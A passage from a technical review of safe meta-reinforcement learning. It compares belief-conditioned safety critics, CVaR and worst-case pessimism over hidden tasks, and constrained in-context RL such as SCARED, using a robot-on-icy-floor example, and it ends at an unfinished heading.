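In the theory, the safety critic takes the whole belief as input. ISDAC's critic instead takes one value of $\xi$ drawn from the encoder's distribution, which does not show how wide that distribution was. Suppose the encoder separates the two floors and the first draw means dry with probability 0.8. The critic then scores a fast step at 1 if the draw means dry and 0.5 if it means ice, when the correct score is 0.90. With $\delta=0.05$, a filter with the exact belief would block the first fast step, but ISDAC's would allow it four times out of five. Because ISDAC draws a new $\xi$ at every step, the robot would behave exactly like posterior sampling with one guess per step, which slips 0.998 times on ice.

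As with PEARL, overlapping values of $\xi$ could bring the estimate closer to 0.90, but the critic learns mostly from values based on a full batch of experience, not from values like those drawn in the first steps of a new task.

A simple but partial fix would be to draw many values of $\xi$ and average the critic's scores. In the floor example, this gives the correct value, $0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.5=0.90$. But each score is computed as if the agent knew the task from then on, so the average would overstate the safety of actions that leave the agent ignorant of the task.

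ISDAC's target has a related flaw. It uses the same $\xi$ at $x'$ as at $x$, whereas the recursion uses the new belief $b'$ for the value after a step. The agent responds to new evidence when it later redraws $\xi$, but the critic's estimate for an action leaves out the benefit of the evidence that action will produce. On the original floor, this doesn't affect the safest policy, because going slowly is always safe and requires no information.

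Giving the cost critic the belief as input matters when the agent must learn something in order to be safe. Suppose the robot has to choose one of two lanes and walk nine fast steps along it. One lane is icy, and it is equally likely to be either. Probing the left lane reveals which lane is icy, but causes a slip with probability 0.1 if the left lane is the icy one. A robot that probes and then takes the dry lane avoids slipping with probability 0.95. A robot that chooses a lane without probing avoids slipping with probability of about 0.50.

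A critic with a fixed latent doesn't account for this advantage. If $\xi$ stands for one particular task, the critic gives the supposedly dry lane a score of 1, and probing can't score higher. If $\xi$ is an ambiguous value that both tasks produce, the critic's score for probing leaves out what the robot would learn, so it is about $0.95\times 0.50=0.48$, slightly below the 0.50 for choosing blindly. In both cases the critic gives the robot no safety reason to probe, although probing would reduce its risk from one half to one twentieth.

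The benchmarks could not have exposed either flaw. The HalfCheetah tasks differ in the direction or velocity that earns reward, but the robot's dynamics and the speed limit are the same in all of them. Whether an action will break the limit depends only on the physical state, so a safety critic without $\xi$ could in principle do just as well. ISDAC must infer the task to earn reward, and it may have learned when reward and safety conflict, but the experiments don't require it to infer any hidden danger.

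A better test would vary friction, payload or the speed limit itself. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) varies the hidden dynamics, infers them with a learned encoder, and filters out unsafe actions using conformal prediction, a statistical method that attaches error margins to predictions. On simulated tasks outside the training distribution, the system reduced violations relative to its baselines while keeping task performance competitive. This shows that adapting a filter to hidden dynamics can help, although the system relies on predicting what will happen next rather than on a long-term safety value. *MESA* (2021) instead adapts the safety critic itself to each new environment, using a small set of stored transitions. The critic doesn't need the belief as an input because it changes with the task, but it cannot adapt until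 those transitions exist.

### Putting the next belief into the target

VariBAD's encoder produces a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at every step. A safety critic that received both, with the updated pair in its target, would learn from

$$y_h=g\Big[(1-\gamma_h)+\gamma_h\,Q_h\big(x',\mu',\sigma',\pi_h(x',\mu',\sigma')\big)\Big].$$

The critic could then give a fast step different values after zero, one and two clean steps, because its inputs would differ. In the two-lane problem, the target after a probe would use a confident belief and a safe choice of lane, so the probe could score 0.95. The same change works for expected cost, with target $c+\gamma Q_c(x',\mu',\sigma',a')$.

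A method for training such a critic already exists for rewards. In what they call state relabelling, Dorfman and colleagues run the encoder over every opening segment of each stored trajectory and attach the resulting mean and variance to the state where that segment ends. Any standard off-policy algorithm (one that can learn from old data) can then train on the relabelled transitions. In their experiments, the agents explored significantly better than PEARL and similar methods, even when those methods could collect new data during training. They also report that the approach made ordinary VariBAD use training data much more efficiently.

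Relabelling also avoids a problem that Rakelly and colleagues found with recurrent networks. On the target-velocity task, replacing PEARL's encoder with a recurrent one gave similar performance, but training the actor and critic on whole trajectories instead of separate transitions made performance much worse. A relabelled transition stores the beliefs before and after the step, so the critic can train on transitions in any order.

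A cost critic that takes the belief as input would need stored beliefs to be recomputed during training, because they go out of date as the encoder changes. In VariBAD, the decoder would also have to predict costs or constraint values, because the encoder learns only from prediction.

The stored data can make this impossible. Dorfman and colleagues show that an encoder may be unable to tell whether two sets of trajectories come from two tasks or from different parts of one. To prevent this, it is enough for the data from every pair of tasks to share some state and action whose results differ between the two tasks. On the floor, a fast step or a probe meets this condition, but a slow step does not. The condition therefore fails if the robots that collected the icy data were careful and took only slow steps.

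No published meta-reinforcement learning system appears to have a cost or safety critic that takes a belief of this kind as input and uses the next belief in its target. The closest work comes from planning and human-robot interaction.

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian et al., 2024) trains a network that takes the mean and standard deviation of a belief and outputs a value, a policy and the probability of failure. To train the failure prediction, it labels each belief by whether the episode failed at any point from then on, so the label includes the effect of anything the agent learned along the way. The tree search that uses these predictions to choose actions needs a model of the problem, which an agent in an unknown task may not have.

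Each of three simulated problems had a maximum failure probability and was run for 100 trials. With a limit of 0.01, the agent failed in 1% of trials when it had to work out its own position and stop at the right place, and never in an aircraft collision problem. With a limit of 0.05, it failed in 5% of trials when managing underground carbon storage. An agent that chose actions by looking one step ahead with the failure prediction alone failed in 80% of the positioning trials, and in carbon storage it never failed but earned no reward. The prediction was useful mainly as part of a search that also considered reward.

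Their search combines the probability $p$ of failing now with the probability $p'$ of failing later as $p+(1-p)p'$, before discounting the later part. This assumes that the two failures are independent, but a hidden task makes them dependent. For two fast steps on the floor, if the second probability averages over both outcomes of the first step, the formula gives $0.1+0.9\times 0.1=0.19$. The true chance of at least one slip is $0.2\times 0.75=0.15$. Li and colleagues' recursion avoids this error because it continues from the belief updated after each outcome.

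*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an earlier safety value on physical states and beliefs. In its main example, a self-driving car does not know whether a person crossing the road is on foot or on a Segway. The value function takes everyone's position and the car's belief about the person's type as input, and its recursion includes the belief update. It assumes the worst the person might do, not the average, but excludes types that currently have too low a probability under the car's belief.

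Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on a simplified version of the problem that can be solved exactly. A car that planned only for the most likely type failed in 11% of trials and took 4.49 seconds on average. A car that always guarded against both types never failed but averaged 6.27 seconds. A car that planned for its own future learning also never failed, and it averaged 4.73 seconds, only 0.24 seconds more than the first car.

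In a larger version, where reinforcement learning approximated the solution, the same method failed in 5.7% of trials against an adversary that kept to the model's assumptions. The car that always guarded against every type failed in 22.3% of trials and ran out of time in most of the others. When the adversary could act as a type that the car had excluded, the car that relied on its belief failed in 36.4% of trials, compared with 8.1% for the one that guarded against every type.

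## Pessimism about tasks not yet ruled out

In Hu and colleagues' trials, the car that always guarded against a type of person that had become unlikely was slow, while the car that dismissed that type was in danger when the evidence was misleading. Any agent that judges costs by the bad cases instead of the average has to make a similar choice about how much to guard against unlikely tasks. It also has to define a bad case, which may be a dangerous task, bad luck within a task, or both.

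### Unknown tasks and bad luck

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty about the task, which experience can remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains within a task. For a robot that always goes fast, the number of slips in ten steps has a variance of 4.5. The difference between the floors accounts for 4 of that, and randomness on ice for the other 0.5. A slip on the first step shows that the floor is icy, and the number of slips in the other nine steps then has a variance of 2.25, all of it due to randomness.

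Rigter also distinguishes robust methods from risk-sensitive ones. A robust method considers a set of plausible tasks without assigning them probabilities, and optimizes for the worst one. It usually compares tasks by their expected outcomes, so it protects against a bad task but not against bad luck within a task. This suits a policy that will run many times, because luck averages out. But it may give up performance in almost every case to improve one that rarely occurs. A risk-sensitive method uses the probabilities, and can accept a small chance of a bad outcome if most outcomes improve enough.

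### From the worst case to CVaR

The simplest form of pessimism is the worst case over the tasks that are still plausible. With $V_c^z(\pi)$ for the expected cost of policy $\pi$ in task $z$, the agent judges the policy by

$$\max_{z:\,b(z)>\epsilon}V_c^z(\pi).$$

If $\epsilon=0$, clean fast steps never remove ice from the set, because its probability shrinks without reaching zero. If $\epsilon=0.05$, ice leaves the set after the third clean step, and the predicted cost of going fast for the other seven steps falls at once from 3.5 to 0. The rule accounts for uncertainty about the task but not for chance outcomes within a task.

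An upper quantile of predicted cost is the level that only a chosen fraction of cases exceed. Which uncertainty it covers depends on what the cases are. For the always-fast robot, the 99th percentile is 5 if the cases are the two floors' expected costs, and 8 if they are whole walks, because the cost of a walk also includes bad luck on ice. A quantile also doesn't depend on how bad the cases beyond it are. For the expected costs, the 79th percentile is 0 and the 81st is 5, because four floors in five are dry.

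Agents that cannot list the tasks often use the highest cost predicted by an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. The networks' predictions tend to differ where data are scarce. Q-Barrier, a method for agents that learn from their history within a cost budget, uses such an ensemble. The agent can also draw several tasks from its belief and use the highest cost among them. If each prediction is an expected cost, both methods account for uncertainty about the task but not for randomness within it. A small number of draws can also miss a dangerous task. When the belief in ice is $b=0.2$, five draws include ice with probability $1-0.8^5\approx 0.67$, so the agent overlooks it about one time in three. After three clean steps, five draws include ice only 14% of the time.

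Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For a cost $C$ whose $u$-quantile is $q_u(C)$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_{1-\gamma}(C)\,d\gamma.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means more caution, and $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary average. An equivalent expression, known as the dual form, reweights the cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{\xi}\;\mathbb E[\xi C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac1\alpha,\;\;\mathbb E[\xi]=1.$$

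An imaginary adversary changes the probabilities of the cases to make the expected cost as high as possible. It can multiply each probability by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1.

Suppose we take the CVaR over the two floors of the expected number of slips when the robot always goes fast, which is 5 on ice and 0 on a dry floor. At $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth of cases is exactly the icy floor, so the CVaR is 5. At $\alpha=0.4$, ice makes up half of the worst cases, so the CVaR is 2.5. At $\alpha=1$, the CVaR is 1, the average over the prior. In general, if the robot's belief in ice is $b$, the CVaR is $5\min(1,b/\alpha)$, so the robot treats ice as certain as long as $b$ is at least $\alpha$.

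The same rule becomes less strict as the belief falls. The table shows the predicted number of slips if the robot goes fast for every remaining step.

| Clean fast steps so far | Belief in ice | Average | CVaR at 0.4 | CVaR at 0.2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 3.5 |

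With a budget of 1 and $\alpha=0.2$, the robot cannot commit to a fast walk at the start, but it can after three clean fast steps. If it takes three slow steps instead, its belief stays at 0.2, and its CVaR falls only from 5 to 3.5, because fewer steps remain.

A limit on CVaR also protects individual tasks better than a limit on the average does. If costs are never negative and the CVaR over tasks is at most $d$, the expected cost in task $z$ is at most $d$ when $p(z)\ge\alpha$, and at most $\alpha d/p(z)$ when the task is rarer. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $d=1$, a robot could still slip up to 200 times on average on a kind of floor that occurs in one task in a thousand, compared with 1,000 times under the same limit on the average. The rarest tasks therefore need a much smaller $\alpha$ or a limit of their own.

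Taking the maximum over a few samples is less cautious than a true worst-case rule. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove for continuous distributions that the worst of $n$ samples is, on average, no more pessimistic than CVaR at level $1/n$. On the floor, the highest cost among five draws averages 3.36, while CVaR at level 0.2, the average over the worst fifth of cases, is 5.

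### One budget for both kinds of uncertainty

So far each case has been a floor, and CVaR has ignored luck. Rigter and colleagues apply it to the total return $G^\pi$ in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which varies with both the task and chance:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G^\pi).$$

The bad cases are now the low returns, so the adversary in the dual form minimizes instead of maximizing. They prove that this adversary can act in two ways. It can multiply the prior probability of task $z$ by a factor $\delta(z)$, and it can multiply the probability of each transition within that task by a factor $\xi_z$. The factors share one budget:

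$$\delta(z)\,\xi_z(x_0,a_0,x_1)\cdots\xi_z(x_{H-1},a_{H-1},x_H)\le\frac1\alpha$$

for every task and every history of $H$ steps.

Suppose each slip reduces the return by 10 and $\alpha=0.1$, so the adversary can multiply the probability of any walk by up to 10. Against the always-fast robot, it uses a factor of 5 to raise the probability of ice from 0.2 to 1, and the remaining factor of 2 to double the probability of the worst half of the walks on ice. The expected number of slips on ice rises from 5 to about 6.2, and the expected return falls from 0 under the true probabilities to about −52.

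If slips did not reduce the return, going fast would always earn 10, so its CVaR would be 10 at any $\alpha$. The method makes the agent averse to low returns but does not limit cost separately. Rigter and colleagues object to constrained methods, arguing that it is unclear which cost penalties produce the desired aversion to risk. Their method also needs such a penalty when the reward does not already account for the harm.

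A policy can be computed by treating the problem as a game between the agent and an adversary. The state includes a number $y$, which starts at $\alpha$. After each action by the agent, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state $x'$ by a factor $\xi(x')$ of at most $1/y$. If $x'$ occurs, $y$ becomes $y\,\xi(x')$, which lowers the limit on the adversary's next factors if it made $x'$ more likely and raises the limit if it made $x'$ less likely. The best expected return the agent can guarantee in this game equals the best achievable CVaR.

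Because $\alpha$ applies to the whole return as judged at the start, the agent's caution doesn't relax after clean steps as it does in the table. With $\alpha=0.2$ and the always-fast robot, the adversary raises the probability of a slip on the first step from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers that of a clean step from 0.9 to 0.5. After a clean step, $y$ is $0.2\times 0.5/0.9=0.111$, which is also the belief in ice, so the adversary can again make ice certain. The table instead applies a level of 0.2 afresh at every belief. A designer who wants clean steps to reduce caution therefore has to reapply the level, and loses the guarantee about the worst fifth of whole walks.

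The algorithm, RA-BAMCP, searches a tree in which the agent's choices, the adversary's choices and random outcomes alternate. The agent tries actions that might have a high value, and the adversary tries perturbations that might have a low one. Since there are infinitely many possible perturbations, the search starts with a few at each node and adds more as it revisits the node. With the published settings, it considers only about ten at a node visited 100,000 times. It selects them by Bayesian optimization. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty, estimates how each perturbation would affect the return, and the search adds the one that could plausibly be worst.

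Rigter and colleagues ran the method for 2,000 episodes in each of two problems, drawing a new task from the prior for each episode. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and makes six bets, each of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units. The chance of winning is unknown but averages 10/11 under the prior. In a driving problem, the agent earns 80 for reaching its destination, minus the travel time. A stretch of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time and a lane takes 7 or 8, with unknown probabilities.

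| Method | Betting: worst 3% | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: mean | Driving: worst 3% | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| CVaR on the average model, α = 0.03 | 0.00 | 10.45 | 15.72 | 20.65 | 26.11 | 30.13 |
| CVaR on the average model, α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 19.33 | 39.86 | 4.20 | 20.42 | 36.64 |
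| Policy gradient, α = 0.03 | 2.90 | 10.57 | 27.34 | 23.92 | 25.38 | 28.97 |
| Policy gradient, α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 19.85 | 46.65 | 10.05 | 24.70 | 49.67 |
| Expected return only | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |

At $\alpha=0.03$, the agent in the betting game almost never bets and keeps its 10 units. At $\alpha=0.2$ in the driving problem, caution raises the average of the worst fifth of returns by 6.3 but lowers the overall mean by 11.8. In the driving problem, the policy-gradient method, which trains a policy directly on CVaR, is slightly better at $\alpha=0.03$ but clearly worse at $\alpha=0.2$.

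The average model replaces the belief with a single average task, which removes uncertainty about the task and leaves only the randomness within it. In the betting game, an agent with a known winning chance of 10/11 would lose six bets in a row in about one in 1.8 million games. With the full prior, that happens in about one in 54 games, because some games are bad and every loss makes further losses more likely. Applying CVaR to the average model at 0.03 therefore left the agent with nothing in the worst 3% of cases. For safe exploration, a risk measure has to act on the belief itself, because averaging over tasks first makes the runs of bad outcomes that a dangerous task produces look rarer than they are.

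An approximate dynamic programme over the whole Bayes-adaptive MDP did as well as RA-BAMCP or slightly better in the betting game, at 10.00 and 20.77, but took 8,620 seconds, compared with 18 or 79 seconds per episode for RA-BAMCP. Choosing perturbations at random, even with twice as many simulations, reduced the worst-3% average in the driving problem from 23.51 to 16.06. The main limitation is still scale, because the search has to compute the belief at every random outcome in the tree, which rules out complex priors.

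### Pessimistic about cost, optimistic about reward

A single risk measure on the return is equally cautious about everything. An agent with a separate cost limit can be cautious about cost and still adventurous about reward. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, do this in LAMBDA, an algorithm that learns a single task from camera images. Its world model has a probability distribution over its parameters $\theta$, and the algorithm solves

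$$\max_\pi\max_{\theta}J_r(\pi,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\theta'}J_c(\pi,\theta')\le d,$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected reward and cost that a model predicts. In practice LAMBDA draws five sets of parameters, simulates the policy in each, and uses the highest reward and the highest cost, which may come from different models. The optimism draws the agent towards behaviour that could turn out well, and the pessimism rules out behaviour that could be too costly.

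The tests used six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. After training, only LAMBDA met the limit in all six, with costs between 9.1 and 23.1. A version that averaged over the five models found less safe and less rewarding policies. During training, however, LAMBDA's cost averaged about 36 per 1,000 steps, and two of the three comparison methods had slightly lower averages. Safety during learning is still an open problem, according to As and colleagues.

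As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, address that problem with CERL. It keeps the pessimistic cost but drops the optimistic reward, and it replaces LAMBDA's Lagrange multiplier with a logarithmic barrier. For an agent that maximizes reward, the objective has the form

$$J_r(\pi)+\eta\log\Big(d-\max_i J_c(\pi,\theta_i)\Big).$$

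The logarithm falls without bound as the pessimistic cost approaches the limit, and the optimizer takes shorter steps near the limit so that each new policy stays within it. A Lagrange multiplier doesn't keep each new policy within the limit, because it rises only after the predicted cost exceeds the limit.

On three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, CERL was the only method to stay within the limit throughout training. LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps (1,500 episodes) to come within it. On one task, LAMBDA ended with slightly more reward. As and colleagues attribute CERL's safety to its optimizer and to better uncertainty estimates from an ensemble. LAMBDA also judged costs by the worst of several models, so pessimism alone was not enough. CERL's formal guarantee also requires a safe starting policy and smoothness conditions that are hard to check.

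Neither algorithm infers a hidden task from a short context, but the way they treat $\theta$ can be applied to a belief over tasks. The agent would draw several tasks from its belief, simulate its policy in each, and require the highest expected cost among them to stay within the budget. The policy must keep updating its belief during each simulation. Otherwise, a robot that is meant to run only until its first slip would keep running after it, and its predicted cost on ice would be 5 instead of about 1.

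Optimism about reward is less useful for a Bayes-adaptive planner than for LAMBDA. LAMBDA's policy doesn't plan to learn about the model, so it needs optimism to make it explore. A Bayes-adaptive planner already includes the reward that information will bring, so a bonus would count that reward twice. In the floor example, optimism would change nothing, because each action earns the same reward on ice as on a dry floor.

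### How many samples are enough

If safety depends on the worst of a few samples, the obvious worry is that none of them resembles the true task. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many samples would make that unlikely. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ models of the dynamics and requires

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every }m=1,\dots,M.$$

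This is the same as a limit on the maximum, with a safety margin $\Delta$. If a single draw is close to the true dynamics with probability at least $p$, then

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)}$$

draws include a close one with probability at least $1-\delta$. The margin covers the remaining difference between that model and the truth. For a robot that must include ice among its samples with 99% probability, the formula gives 21 draws if a fifth of floors are icy and 4,603 if one in a thousand is. LAMBDA's five samples would be far too few in either case. Vignola and colleagues call their own bound conservative and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

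SBSRL draws its models once from the prior, then adjusts them to stay within the range the data allow instead of drawing new ones. This matters for rare dangers such as ice. An agent that redraws tasks from its belief is less likely to include an icy task after each step without incident, but an agent that keeps its first draws retains any icy task among them until the evidence excludes it. As with CERL, the guarantee needs a safe starting point, here a policy that meets the limit with a margin in every model the prior allows. In a family of tasks, that would be a jointly safe policy.

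On two simulated balancing problems, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both. With SBSRL, a small remote-controlled race car also stayed within its limit over three runs while learning to drive around a pile of tyres, starting from recorded drives. Using only the average of the cost critics led to more costly collisions. These results support Vignola and colleagues' case for keeping samples separate, although each experiment involved a single task with unknown dynamics.

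Wang and Zhou apply CVaR to the belief at every step of planning. Their notation gives a larger level to a more cautious agent, but with $\alpha$ as the fraction of worst cases, their equation for the value of a state is

$$V(x)=\max_a\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,z\sim b}\Big[r_z(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_z\big[V(x')\big]\Big].$$

Inside the brackets, the expectation $\mathbb E_z$ averages out chance within each task, so CVaR acts only on uncertainty about the task. They prove that, for a given policy, this value is below the true value by an average amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of observations. Four times as much data halves the pessimism. On the floor, pessimism fades much faster because the robot has only two distinct possibilities to tell apart, and every clean fast step halves the odds of ice. Their agent has to estimate continuous transition probabilities.

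They tested the method on a slippery four-by-four grid with holes, where the agent did not know its chance of climbing out of a hole. When that chance was 0.1 per attempt, the most cautious CVaR level tested, 0.01, lost the least reward. When the chance was 0.6 or 0.8, a level of 0.2 lost the least. Posterior sampling lost more reward than CVaR at 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 in all these settings. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how hard it is to recover from a mistake, which the agent may not know in advance. As in the work of Rigter and colleagues, the agent had no separate cost limit, and a hole mattered only because it delayed the reward.

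### Caution built in during training

In all these methods, the agent considers bad cases while it plans or learns its task. An agent whose parameters are fixed after meta-training can instead learn to be cautious during meta-training. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) optimizes the CVaR of return over tasks, so the agent learns to do well in the tasks where its return is lowest. The paper's algorithm samples hard tasks more often, in line with the dual form of CVaR.

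Suppose each slip again reduces the return by 10. Probing and then choosing a speed earns 9 on a dry floor and 2.6 on ice, while going slowly throughout earns 4 on both. At $\alpha=0.4$, the training objective weights the two floors equally, so probing averages 5.8 and is better than going slowly. At $\alpha=0.2$, only the icy floor counts, and going slowly is best because nothing earns more than 4 there. The agent trained at $\alpha=0.2$ therefore never finds out which floor it is on, so pessimism can prevent exploration.

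Oversampling hard tasks improves the policy across the whole episode. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning with Prior Regularization*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) focus on the period before adaptation. They extend PEARL, whose policy acts on a $z$ drawn from the prior when the context is empty. They add a regularization term that makes training account for the policy's performance with this draw as well as after adaptation. In the floor example, penalizing first-episode falls in training would push the policy towards slower steps whenever $z$ comes from the prior.

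This helps only if the policy can tell whether $z$ was drawn from the prior or inferred from experience, such as ten fast steps without a slip. Otherwise, it must be equally cautious in both cases, and it loses reward when those steps already indicate that the floor is dry. Giving the policy the width of the belief as an input avoids this problem.

### Counting the same doubt twice

These methods are easy to combine. A designer might oversample dangerous tasks in training, take the highest cost from an ensemble, apply CVaR to the result and shrink the budget. But several of these steps respond to the same uncertainty, so together they can make the agent far more cautious than the designer intended.

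Suppose a designer wants CVaR at 0.4, which puts the cost of always going fast at 2.5. Training at that level raises the share of icy floors from 0.2 to 0.5, so an encoder that learns from those floors will start each new task with a belief of 0.5 in ice. If the agent then applies CVaR at 0.4 again, to that belief, it treats ice as certain and predicts a cost of 5, the worst case. The shared budget in the proof by Rigter and colleagues avoids this, because whatever the adversary uses on the prior is no longer available for anything else.

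Pessimism can also count the same risk more than once over time. Suppose the robot facing two lanes, one of them icy, now takes five fast steps in the left lane and then five in the right. Whichever lane is icy, it takes five steps on ice and slips 2.5 times on average, so not knowing the task adds no risk to the total. Choosing the worst task separately at each step means treating the left lane as icy for the first half of the walk and the right lane as icy for the second. This gives an average of five slips, even though no task makes both lanes icy. Wang and Zhou's equation has this property because it is equivalent to drawing a new task independently at every step. SBSRL evaluates the whole episode within each sampled model, so it would give 2.5 slips.

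The usual reply is that stacked precautions compensate for overconfident beliefs. An encoder may assign ice a probability of 0.02 when the correct figure is 0.2. CVaR at level 0.2 would then put the cost of always going fast at 0.5 instead of 5. Lowering the level to 0.02 would bring the cost back to 5, although that level would look absurdly cautious to anyone who trusted the encoder. Tests are needed to establish whether learned beliefs are this overconfident.

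The reply justifies only some kinds of extra caution. CVaR only reweights the probabilities it receives, so if the encoder gives ice a probability of zero, ice has no effect on CVaR at any level of $\alpha$. Drawing more samples from the same belief fails for the same reason. A worst case over a fixed list of tasks would still include ice, and so would a belief that always keeps a small share of the prior. For example, if an agent mixes 10% of the prior into its belief, the probability of ice never falls below 0.02 without direct proof that the floor is dry, and with CVaR at 0.02 it still acts as if ice were certain. This caution sacrifices a lot of performance on a floor that ten clean steps have shown to be almost certainly dry, so it is worthwhile only if the encoder's errors are as large as assumed in the reply.

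## Learning from history within a cost budget

An overconfident encoder makes every rule that relies on its belief unreliable. Some agents have no explicit belief and instead learn to act directly on their history in the task. In-context reinforcement learning uses a sequence model, usually a transformer, to output the next action given this history, which covers the current episode and all earlier episodes in the same task. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so the agent's behaviour changes only as the history grows. RL² was an early example.

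Algorithm distillation trains such a network by imitation. The designer runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks, saves each complete learning history, and trains a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because rewards rise over each history, the network learns to imitate the improvement. Reinforcement pretraining instead trains the network to maximize reward over many episodes in each task, as RL² did. A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) learns to predict the best action for a task from a sample of experience in that task.

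### How the history stands in for a belief

A network that reads the whole history lacks no information that a belief would give it, but how it uses that information depends on its training. For a DPT, the ideal case has an exact answer. Let $a^*$ be the best action in the sampled task and $D$ the record. The training loss $\mathbb E[-\log\pi(a^*\mid D)]$ is lowest when

$$\pi(a\mid D)=P(a^*=a\mid D)=\sum_z b(z)\,\pi^*_z(a),$$

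where $\pi^*_z$ is the best policy for task $z$. The network then chooses each action exactly as often as the belief says it is the right one. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes this as implicit posterior sampling.

DPT has the same weakness as posterior sampling. On the floor with a budget of zero, an ideal DPT whose record grows after every step behaves like the robot that redraws its guess each time. It never probes, and on ice it almost always slips once. A network can therefore act unsafely even when its implicit belief is perfect.

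Real networks only approximate posterior sampling. *Vintix II* (2026) reports that a DPT's action distributions narrow as its context grows from zero to 500 transitions, and treats this as consistent with posterior sampling. This evidence is weak, because the distributions would also narrow if the network became confident for bad reasons.

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) apply two stricter tests. The first checks that contexts containing the same evidence lead to the same action probabilities. For instance, three clean fast steps and three slow ones should leave the robot with the same belief, whatever their order. The second checks that the network's action probabilities after a step, averaged over the outcomes it predicts, equal those before the step. The robot's belief in ice should balance in the same way. If it is 0.2 before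 a fast step, it will be 0.111 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1 afterwards, which averages 0.2.

In three kinds of bandit problem, DPT and two variants failed the first test, and the variants, which also predict rewards, failed the second. They failed even when their decisions were about as good as those of Thompson sampling, the standard form of posterior sampling for bandits. Forcing the network to ignore the order of the context did not remove the failures. The results show that good decisions do not prove a correct belief, but they are only indirect evidence about safe agents because none of these problems had costs.

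As with RL², there is no explicit belief that a designer can read or apply CVaR to. For safety, the designer can instead train the policy to stay within a cost budget, or train a cost critic on the same history and use it to check each action.

### SCARED: a limit on every episode

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, take the first approach. Their algorithm, SCARED, pretrains a transformer by reinforcement learning on many tasks. If $G(\tau_k)$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ are the total reward and cost of episode $k$, the aim over $K$ episodes in one task is

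$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)]\le d\;\text{ for every }k.$$

A careful tenth episode therefore cannot make up for a reckless first one.

The standard treatment gives each of the $K$ limits its own Lagrange multiplier. Moeini and colleagues found this unstable. The designer has to fix the number of episodes in advance, and if some training runs contain fewer, the multipliers for later episodes get fewer updates. Separate multipliers also serve little purpose, since every episode has the same cost function and budget.

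A single ordinary multiplier causes a different problem. Write $g_k(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)]-d$ for the amount by which episode $k$ exceeds the budget. Suppose $d=1$, and the robot on ice slips five times in its first episode and never in the next nine. The sum of the $g_k$ is $4-9=-5$, so the ordinary penalty $\lambda\sum_k g_k$ becomes a bonus. The multiplier also goes on penalizing cost in episodes that are already within budget. SCARED therefore counts only the overruns:

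$$L_\Sigma(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{g_k(\pi),0\}.$$

The first episode now adds $4\lambda$ to the penalty and the others add nothing. After each improvement of the policy, the multiplier moves according to the worst episode,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\max_k g_k(\pi)\Big\},$$

with step size $\eta$. It rises as long as any episode is over budget.

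Penalizing only overruns also makes the exact size of $\lambda$ less important. The robot that can see the ice has a budget of 0.25 slips. Each fast step earns 0.6 more reward and causes 0.5 slips, so the break-even penalty is 1.2 per slip. With an ordinary multiplier of 2, the robot's best policy is to go slowly, earning 4 and leaving the budget unused. With the SCARED penalty at 2, or any other value above 1.2, its best policy is to use the budget exactly, taking half a fast step on average and earning 4.3. In optimization theory, such a penalty is called exact, and the name SCARED refers to this term.

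### What the fixed-point theorem guarantees

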